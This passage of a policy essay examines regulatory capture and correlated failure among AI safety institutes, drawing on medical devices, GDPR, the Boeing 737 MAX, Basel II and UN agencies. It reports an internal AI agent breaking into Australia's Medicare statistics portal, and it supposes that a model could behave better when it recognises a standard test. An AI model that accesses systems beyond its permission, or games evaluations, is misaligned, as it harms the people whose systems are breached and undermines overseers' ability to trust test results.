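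Medical device makers have had a more direct choice. Under EU rules from the 1990s, a manufacturer of higher-risk devices needed a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government had authorized to inspect products and factories. The manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member state, and paid its fees. One certificate allowed the manufacturer to sell the device throughout the EU.

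The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for its breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. American inspectors found serious manufacturing faults at PIP in 2000, but the European certificate remained valid.

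French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP breast implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. The EU Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that a device broke the rules.

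In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fake hip implant with dangerous flaws and found certifiers who appeared willing to approve it. This is better evidence that companies could shop for leniency than the PIP case, which people often cite as an example of capture. PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and there is little sign that it chose TÜV Rheinland for being lax.

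The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, which took effect in 2021:

- Every certifier had to apply for authorization again, and experts from other countries and the European Commission helped to assess it.
- Certifiers must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years.
- A manufacturer cannot apply to two certifiers at once for the same device, and must disclose earlier refusals.
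- Independent experts review the clinical evidence for certain high-risk devices, although certifiers can depart from their advice if they explain why.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, so the reform limits the effects of this incentive but does not remove it. The stricter checks also created a bottleneck. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly because the remaining certifiers could not process them in time.

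### What makes one weak regulator decisive

The two systems share four conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Data protection | Medical devices before the reform |
|---|---|---|
| One decision counts everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| The company chooses who decides | Indirectly, through its main establishment | Directly |
| The decider's side gains from keeping the company | The country gains jobs and taxes | The certifier earns fees |
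| A higher body can overrule the decision | Yes, if other authorities object | No routine review of certificates |

Mutual recognition (the first condition) spreads the effects of a bad decision, but free choice makes the weakest regulator decisive. Suppose one regulator in five is lenient. If officials assign companies at random, a fifth of the companies will get the lenient regulator, whereas all of them could go to it if they were free to choose. The earlier 67% success rate, for a developer that needed approval from only one of five regulators, depends on this freedom to choose.

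The third condition gives regulators a reason to compete for companies. That incentive can be weaker when moving is expensive, since Meta cannot relocate its European headquarters as easily as an implant maker can hire a new certifier. But the expense of moving also makes a bad match between a company and its regulator last longer.

Appeals reduce the danger most when someone with different interests can start them. In the Irish cases, regulators in other countries had no local jobs at stake and could force a vote. But they could object only once there was a draft decision, so appeals were little help during long investigations.

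### When the strictest regulator leads

Having several regulators can also help the public. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, and in 2023 its regulator used an emergency power to act against Meta's targeted advertising without waiting for Ireland's regulator. From August 14 it fined Meta 1 million kroner (about €85,000) a day (Euronews, 2023). On October 27 the European Data Protection Board gave Ireland's regulator two weeks to ban Meta from using personal data for targeted advertising on the disputed legal grounds throughout the European Economic Area, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EDPB issues 'urgent binding decision' on Meta* (2023).

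Norway's fines alone probably would not have changed Meta's behavior across Europe. Even if they had run without a break until the Board's decision, they would have totaled only about €6 million, less than Meta's worldwide revenue for one hour. Norway's advantage was that it could act independently and then ask a higher body to apply the restriction everywhere. Acting alone, it could have protected only Norwegians.

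A strict regulator can raise standards in other countries without an international body above it, if its market is too valuable to leave and companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone. An AI developer might apply one country's safety tests to a model before releasing it worldwide. But if the country regulates a feature that the developer can switch off just in that country, users elsewhere may gain nothing.

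The international network of AI institutes does not yet meet the first condition for a race to the weakest regulator, because no member's test result permits a developer to release a model in another country. That would change if governments agreed to accept one another's results to spare developers repeated tests. The choice of institute would then matter a great deal, especially if a developer could have its model tested in a country competing for its data centers.

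## Can a whole network of regulators be captured at once?

The AI institutes in the international network do not have to accept one another's test results, but they could still fail together. Correlated capture occurs when one influence captures several regulators because they depend on the same experts, data, money or methods. A captor that can shape a test used by ten institutes affects the conclusions of all ten, including any it has never contacted. In the earlier example with five regulators, a common cause like this removed nearly all the protection of requiring all five to approve.

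Regulators can also share an honest mistake. If ten institutes rely on the same faulty test, they will all miss the same danger. This is capture only if a developer or a state repeatedly steered them towards such tests for its own benefit.

### What AI institutes have in common

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first joint test, in late 2024, was small. According to the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard benchmarks on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and met weekly to coordinate the tests and analyze the results.

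Later exercises involved more members. The network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members, all except the United States, as participants in a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, which tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

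Anyone can download Llama, so the institutes needed no permission to test it. For the strongest models, the American and British institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the American institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, published by its parent agency, NIST. MeriTalk reports that the institute also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

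The British institute's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company held back because it might find and exploit security flaws. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings. Any other government that relied on those findings also relied on access that Anthropic had chosen to give. If Anthropic had supplied a less capable version, it would have misled all of these governments at once, although there is no sign that it did.

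The American government could exploit the same dependence. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, and lifted the restriction by the end of the month (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). A similar order could cut off every foreign institute at once. Even the EU's AI Office, with its legal powers, might struggle to enforce a demand if the developer's home government had forbidden compliance.

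The second shared input is people. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, its research director and later its chief scientist, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to UKTN (2024). In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that safety work inside AI companies tends to follow a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. An institute that recruits mostly from those companies may inherit the same habits. But Irving came to this view after leaving DeepMind, so former employees do not necessarily keep their old employer's outlook.

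Most of the British institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. That suggests they care about the work, but it also means a job at a developer would be a large raise. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

Institutes and developers may also use the same outside evaluators. A British job advertisement copied by Jobs Radar says staff may collaborate with leading AI developers and with METR and FAR, two AI safety research organizations. Developers have even more influence over the tests they publish themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies select. It is less clear how often several institutes depend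 on the same evaluator.

The institutes are also moving towards common methods. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on existing publications, most notably one from NIST, the agency that houses the American institute. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they could also give the institutes the same blind spot. For example, a model that recognized a standard test and behaved better during it could fool every institute that used the test.

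Political influence over the American institute could therefore affect the others. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says that the White House recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. The institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. In April its new director, Collin Burns, left within days. Sources told The Washington Post that the administration had pushed Burns out because of an earlier job at Anthropic, a company it was in conflict with.

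Critics fear the White House could change or suppress the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties could bring the institute more attention and money. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding or used the institute to influence the network's guidance.

### The Medicare breach

A case from Australia shows how little a regulator may know if a developer does not tell it. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents to reconstruct what happened next:

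- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past training and testing.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On September 11, the agency's staff found the email.
- Nine days after OpenAI sent the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

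OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to tell the government after recording the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it yet.

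Australia's membership of the network could not supply the missing information, because members can share only what at least one of them knows. Better access to new models might not have helped either, because the American agreements provide for tests before release, and the agent ran on an internal model during training, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). If all ten members had been judging the safety of OpenAI's agents that August, they could all have lacked the same important fact.

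This was information dependence, but there is no evidence of capture. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for both the breach and the company's response. Its chief strategy officer then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry and described new safeguards (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The breach has also strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, which a company trying to capture its regulators would not want.

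### How the Boeing 737 MAX won approval around the world

Aviation shows how one regulator's failure can spread through a network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do many safety checks on its behalf. At Boeing, the unit that did this work had about 1,500 employees, who knew the aircraft well but were on Boeing's payroll. Fewer than 50 FAA officials oversaw the unit.

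The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they could push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it force the nose down repeatedly. In 2016 Boeing changed the design so that MCAS could move part of the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

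Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and European regulators followed within weeks. Agreements designed to avoid repeating work let them rely on American checks for much of the design, and they did not examine MCAS closely. Brazil's regulator, however, included MCAS among the changes that pilots had to learn about.

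In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate did not become public until December 2019. On March 10, 2019, a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia, and regulators responded at different speeds:

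- On March 11, China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft, while the FAA told other countries that it was still safe to fly.
- On March 12, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU stopped flights. The FAA said it saw no basis for doing the same.
- On March 13, Canada grounded the aircraft, followed by the United States.

The approvals were closely correlated because so many countries relied on the same American checks. Boeing did not have to influence European regulators to benefit from their trust in the FAA. The decisions to ground the aircraft were more independent because each country could act alone and everyone could see that two new planes had crashed in five months. A flaw in an AI model may be much harder to see, so other institutes might not know to stop trusting the institute that first evaluated it.

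Deception explains much of the FAA's failure over MCAS, but some evidence points to capture. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety issues after Boeing objected. There is no comparable evidence that the foreign regulators were captured. They seem to have inherited the FAA's mistake, and they relied on the agency less afterwards. The EU did its own review of the redesigned aircraft and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

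### Did large banks capture the Basel Committee?

Influence can also enter a network through its common rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central bankers and regulators to agree how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. It has no power to enforce its standards, so national regulators put them into practice.

Under the committee's original 1988 rules, a bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company. Basel II, negotiated between 1999 and 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of how risky their loans were. If a bank's estimates halved the risk weight of a €100 loan, the bank would need only €4 of capital for it. Regulators had to approve the banks' methods, but they now depended on the banks for much of the calculation.

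*From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) argues that Basel II fell far short of its creators' aims, and elsewhere Lall attributes this to regulatory capture. On this account, large international banks shaped the rules at the expense of smaller competitors and financial stability. They could do this because they had close contacts with the Basel Committee and reached it early, while the main choices were still open. Smaller banks and other critics arrived later, when those choices were harder to reverse. Lall (2009) therefore treats capture as a process that unfolds over time.

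The results of Basel II give this argument some support. The committee intended to keep total capital in the banking system about the same. But when American regulators tested the new rules on 26 banks, the banks' minimum capital requirements fell by 15.5% overall.

*Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (Young, 2012) used documents and interviews to trace lobbying during the same negotiations, and reached a different conclusion. Young found that banks had extensive access to the committee but often failed to influence its decisions. For example, large banks wanted to calculate their required capital using full models of their loan portfolios. The committee refused, and let them supply only certain estimates for a formula it controlled.

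Lall and Young reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Suppose we score the old rules 0 and the banks' ideal rules 100, and the committee settles on 60. A researcher who looks at who gained will see the 60 points that banks won. One who tracks the banks' demands will also see the 40 points they didn't win, and may find that regulators wanted some of the change anyway.

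It is harder to establish why regulators came to favor banks' own estimates. Many thought the old rules were crude because they required as much capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a weak one. Young's approach could miss some of the banks' influence if they had shaped this belief before the formal negotiations, while Lall's could mistake agreement for capture if regulators reached it independently. *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis* (Macartney, Howarth and James, 2020) still treats the extent of banks' influence as debated.

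Lall gives good evidence that Basel II favored large banks, but Young's evidence makes it hard to conclude that these banks controlled the committee. Even partial influence, though, could help large banks shape rules in countries where they have never lobbied. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, finds that countries with small banks and new financial markets have adopted Basel standards meant for large international banks.

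*The Case for Divergence in the Governance of the Global Economy* (Dieter and Higgott, 2012) argues that differences between national financial rules would make the whole system more stable. The same reasoning suggests that AI institutes should not all use the same tests. But variety helps most when a company cannot choose which rules to follow.

### How to measure the links between institutes

Researchers could start with a table of what each institute depends on. The British row might look like this:

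| Institute | Staff from developers | Funder | Access to models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | British government (£360 million) | Voluntary, with no information about how leading models are trained | Its own tests, plus network guidance that builds on American guidance |

With similar rows for the other nine members, researchers could calculate how much each pair has in common. If one institute uses ten tests, another uses eight, and six appear on both lists, there are 12 different tests and the overlap is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. Researchers could do the same for former employers and outside evaluators. Funding would probably overlap less, since national governments pay for their own institutes. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

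Overlap shows where institutes might fail together, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers could give the institutes models with known flaws and compare which flaws each institute misses. Suppose two institutes each miss 20 flaws out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would miss about four of the same flaws. If they miss 12 of the same flaws, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of AI models, ten institutes with that average correlation would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to 5.3.

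Researchers would then need to separate capture from shared mistakes. Suppose a developer helped to write the tests, and its models contain 25 of the 100 flaws. If the 12 joint misses were spread evenly, about three would be in that developer's models. Finding ten there would be suspicious, although those models' flaws might be harder to find.

### When sharing is worth the risk

Shared expertise can make each institute harder to capture, because a small team with another institute's tools can check a developer's claims for itself. In 2025 the British institute's chief technology officer visited Australia to advise government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year.

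Whether this benefit outweighs the risk of failing together depends on how vulnerable the institutes were before sharing. Suppose that sharing lowers each institute's chance of capture to 10%, but means that a captor always gets all five institutes or none, so it controls a majority 10% of the time. If each institute had faced an independent 40% risk before, a captor would have controlled a majority 32% of the time, so sharing makes them much safer. If each had faced an independent 20% risk, a captor would have controlled a majority only 5.8% of the time, so sharing makes them less safe.

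Sharing can also help a weaker country resist pressure. A small institute that refuses to shorten a test can point out that nine other members use the same one, which makes it harder for a developer to portray the test as unreasonable. Partners also give a weaker country an alternative to relying on a powerful state. After the second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to French investigators, although the aircraft's manufacturer and main regulator were American.

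Institutes can share tools and still make some judgments independently. In the network's first joint test, they used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, which gave them a chance to notice errors caused by either one. Publishing separately also helps, because the White House has no direct authority over what the British institute publishes, even though the American institute had stopped releasing its research by November 2026. That independence matters less if the British institute needs American companies' permission to test their models.

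## How do powerful states gain control of UN agencies?

Every member state of a UN agency has some say over who runs it, and a central AI body would probably work in a similar way. By contrast, the White House can't choose who runs Britain's AI institute. In existing UN agencies, powerful states have won elections, removed an official they disliked, placed their citizens in senior jobs and used money to gain influence. It is much harder to show that these successes changed what the agencies decided.

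### How a specialized agency works

The UN has fifteen specialized agencies, including the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Most have the same basic parts:

- An assembly of all the members meets every one to four years to approve the budget and, in many agencies, elect the head. Each state has one vote.
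- A smaller council of member states supervises the agency between these meetings.
- A secretariat does the daily work. Its head hires staff and has a large influence over what reaches the members for a decision.
- The money comes partly from assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues based largely on each country's wealth, and partly from voluntary contributions. Donors often earmark the latter, meaning that they choose what the agency spends them on.

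Suppose an AI agency has a budget of $100 million, of which $20 million comes from dues. Its richest member pays 22% of the dues, or $4.4 million, and gives another $30 million for research on AI and cyberattacks. That member has only one vote, but it supplies more than a third of the budget and has decided how the agency will spend most of that money. If the staff think job losses from AI deserve more attention, they have to find another donor.

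The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are exceptions, because richer members have more votes. By convention, an American leads the World Bank and a European leads the IMF.

Article 100 of the UN Charter offers a benchmark for judging whether a state has captured a secretariat. It forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them in their work. Most specialized agencies have a similar rule. By that standard, a government may campaign for a candidate but may not tell the winner what to write in a report.

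### Winning elections

| Election | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| FAO, 2019 | Qu Dongyu (China) | 108, against 71 for France's candidate and 12 for Georgia's |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), 2020 | Daren Tang (Singapore) | 55, against 28 for China's candidate |
| ITU, 2022 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States) | 139, against 25 for Russia's candidate |
| ITU, 2026 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States) | 164 of 173, unopposed |

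China's victory in the FAO election is the best-known case of alleged vote buying. Cameroon's candidate withdrew a few months before the election, after China canceled about $78 million of Cameroon's debt. News reports also said that China threatened to restrict imports from South American countries and that delegates photographed their ballots. A photograph lets a government check that it got the vote it paid for, which a secret ballot is supposed to prevent.

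But China often cancels African debts, and nobody has shown that this cancellation was payment for the withdrawal. Qu was also a vice-minister of agriculture with relevant experience, and the opposition was divided because the United States supported the Georgian candidate while the EU supported the French one. Qu needed 96 votes to win in the first round, so bribes or threats would have had to change at least 13 votes to secure that win.

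After that election, Chinese citizens headed four of the fifteen specialized agencies: the FAO, ICAO, the ITU and the UN Industrial Development Organization. No other country headed more than one. The United States then campaigned against Wang Binying, a Chinese official who had worked at WIPO for decades and wanted to lead it. American officials argued that a country they accused of stealing intellectual property should not run the agency that protects it. China's ambassador accused Washington of pressuring other governments. To block Wang, the United States only had to help unite the opposition behind another candidate, who did not need to be American.

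By early 2023, the FAO was the only one of the four that still had a Chinese head. At the ITU, Bogdan-Martin had succeeded Houlin Zhao of China. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* quotes an American official who called the resources the US government put into the campaign "truly impressive". But Bogdan-Martin had also worked at the ITU since the 1990s, and Russia's candidate ran seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The size of the victory is therefore weak evidence of how many votes the American campaign won.

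Bogdan-Martin won a second term unopposed in November 2026 (Telecompaper, *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*). The United States also won seats on the ITU's 48-member Council, which controls its spending, and on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which settles disputes over radio frequencies and satellites, as did China. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) welcomes the new leadership team as one that keeps democratic nations in control, although the new deputy head comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. Alexander is a former senior US official, and a Chinese official might have described the four Chinese nationals who headed UN agencies in 2020 just as favorably.

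These elections show how rivalry can protect a central body. China's success at the FAO led the United States to take the next elections more seriously. This protection would be much weaker if the two countries wanted the same thing, such as an AI agency that left their own developers alone.

### Removing an unwelcome head

A state that loses an election, or regrets the result, can try to remove the winner. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is independent of the UN but has a similar structure. In 2000 its members unanimously reelected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Two years later the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his resignation. Bustani refused and said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organization. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors could have looked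 for chemical weapons there, which might have weakened the American case for war.

In April 2002, OPCW members voted to dismiss Bustani by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the votes of about a third of the members were enough to remove him. In 2003, after the OPCW had appointed a new director-general, an international employment tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation.

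The removal is stronger evidence of steering than any of the elections, because a tribunal found that the organization had violated its head's independence. How much the removal changed is less clear. Iraq did not join the OPCW until 2009, but a separate team of UN inspectors returned to the country in November 2002, and the war began anyway. The larger effect may have been on later heads of international organizations, who now knew they could be removed for angering their largest contributor.

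### Placing staff

Novosad and Werker (2019) recorded the nationalities of the people in about 80 of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat, the UN's central staff, for each year from 1947 to 2007. They divided each country's share of these posts by its share of the world's population. The most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. The United States was also overrepresented, while China's share of the posts was far below its share of the world's population.

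In 1965, Western Europe and countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia had 18% of the world's population and held 41% of the posts. By 2005, they had 13% of the population and held 45% of the posts. By Novosad and Werker's measure, their overrepresentation grew from 2.3 times to 3.5 times. The American share of posts fell over the same period, and citizens of other rich democracies mostly took the places that Americans lost.

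Spending on diplomacy predicted a country's success more reliably than military spending or the size of its economy. That might reflect skillful lobbying, but countries that invest in diplomacy probably also produce more qualified diplomats. Novosad and Werker tried to account for this by controlling for education and corruption levels, as rough proxies for the quality of individual candidates.

Merit does not easily explain why the same countries keep the same senior UN posts. Under a General Assembly rule cited in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, a senior post should not normally pass between citizens of the same country. But The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes departments that permanent members of the Security Council have treated as their own.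 France has held peacekeeping, the United States political affairs, Russia counterterrorism and Britain humanitarian affairs.

The UN's staff as a whole has become more representative. Researchers who studied 35 UN bodies between 1997 and 2015 attribute this to growing pressure for secretariats to reflect the world's population. An AI agency might have a diverse staff and still let two or three countries control the department that tests models.

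### Paying for votes and staying informal

Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms, so researchers can compare how other countries treat them before, during and after their terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Kuziemko and Werker found that when a developing country joined the Council, its aid from the United States rose by 59% (about $16 million a year on average) and its aid from the UN rose by 8% (about $1 million). The increase was larger in years with major diplomatic events, and it disappeared soon after the country left.

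The timing makes it unlikely that these countries happened to need more aid. But it doesn't show how many votes the money changed, since the United States may also have rewarded governments that already agreed with it. Threats are sometimes easier to see. After Yemen voted in 1990 against authorizing war with Iraq, the United States cut about $70 million in aid.

*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2015) examined up to 314 IMF loan programs for 101 countries and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received about 30% fewer conditions on their loans. The IMF's rules do not provide for rewarding Council members. The paper concluded that the IMF's most powerful members had used the loans to gain influence at the UN.

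Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains how a powerful state can sometimes control an international organization whose rules look fair. In Stone's account, the organization usually follows its formal rules, which give smaller states enough influence to make membership worthwhile. But when the leading state has a vital interest at stake, it can take over informally, by calling the organization's head or talking to the staff before a proposal reaches the board. Other members tolerate this if it happens rarely, because the organization would be worth less to them if its most powerful member left.

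This kind of control would be hard to detect in an AI agency. An agency might review 100 models and score the strictness of each review from 0 to 100. Its reviews might normally score 80, but only 40 in five cases where a powerful state intervenes to protect its own developers. The average would then fall only from 80 to 78. An auditor who looked at the average would probably miss the problem, even if those five models were the most dangerous.

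### Does winning the top post change decisions?

The best measurements of national influence in UN agencies concern staffing. A study of 25 agencies from 1996 to 2022 found that a country gained professional staff in an agency after one of its citizens became the head. Countries with close ties to the head's country gained staff too, and the head's country tended to give the agency more voluntary funding. There was some evidence that agencies performed worse when their staff were more concentrated by nationality. More staff from one country could bring its views into an agency's work, but the study did not test whether agencies' decisions moved in that country's favor.

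An agency's leadership may affect its decisions. Kuziemko and Werker found that the extra UN aid for Security Council members came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, which only Americans led during the period they studied. But the United States was also one of UNICEF's largest donors, so its influence may have come from its money instead.

The most disputed case involving China is ICAO's treatment of Taiwan, which manages busy airspace but is not a UN member. Taiwan attended ICAO's assembly as a guest in 2013. Fang Liu of China became secretary general in 2015, and Taiwan was not invited in 2016. The change may reflect Chinese leadership of the agency, but Taiwan had also just elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. The World Health Organization stopped inviting Taiwan to its assembly in 2017 and continued to exclude it under an Ethiopian head. ICAO did not invite Taiwan in 2022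 either, a year after a Colombian replaced Liu.

Beijing's influence as a member state therefore explains Taiwan's exclusion better than Liu's nationality does. Many governments accept China's position that Taiwan is not a separate state, so ICAO is doing what those members want when it excludes Taiwan, even if air safety suffers. It is harder to defend ICAO's decision to block researchers and others on Twitter for criticizing the exclusion in January 2020, during the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak. ICAO claimed it was protecting the quality of discussion. A secretariat that silences critics of one member's policy is no longer neutral, although nobody has shown that Liu or Beijing ordered the blocks.

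Other examples are weaker. As head of the ITU, Zhao said in 2019 that there was no proof for American security concerns about Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. This helped a company from Zhao's own country, but the ITU does not decide whose equipment its members buy. UN agencies have also supported the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. But the UN Development Programme agreed to cooperate with it in 2016 under Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand.

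By the standard of Article 100, the American campaign against Bustani is better evidence of improper influence than anything in the record of the four Chinese agency heads. This is partly because the United States has had more opportunity to exert influence. It has been the largest contributor to most of these organizations for decades, while China had four agency heads for only about two years.

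### Choosing the UN's AI scientists

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no power over developers, but governments may rely on its description of the risks. Secretary-General António Guterres selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years and do not represent their governments.

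In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the whole list of nominees to the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN, and that Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a large state-owned bank.

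The same concern applies to companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel needs some members who know how companies build AI, but even a few can have a large influence if they write the chapters on their own field or if the panel requires consensus. The resolution that created the panel left its procedures vague, and Britain urged the members to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

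Governments disagreed about how to keep the panel independent of governments. Developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions were partly self-interested. A process based on reputation alone might leave out developing countries, which have fewer famous AI researchers, while richer countries could expect to do well under it.

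The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026 that defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes this definition. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but the panel's definition omits both the objectives and the people who set them. Salvaggio argues that this draws attention from developers' responsibility, which suits the industry.

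There is little reason to see capture here. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed, and Salvaggio offers no evidence that companies asked the panel for its wording. A developer that controlled the panel would also have wanted a different report. The report states that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an urgent call for safeguards that presents evidence of harm to women, children and democratic institutions.

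States have continued to argue over the UN's work on AI. On November 25 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution that deals partly with support for the panel. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favor, 57 against and 47 abstentions. The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies, and the EU objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before discussions there had properly begun. Russia denied that the draft duplicated other work. The dispute was public and the vote was recorded, so this is ordinary diplomacy by the same standard as the American vote against the panel.

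### The contest for Secretary-General

Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office on December 31, 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). The General Assembly then appoints the person the Council recommends.

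The Council held its tenth informal poll on November 30. It does not publish the results, but AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these figures for the leading candidates:

| Candidate | In favor | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
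| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

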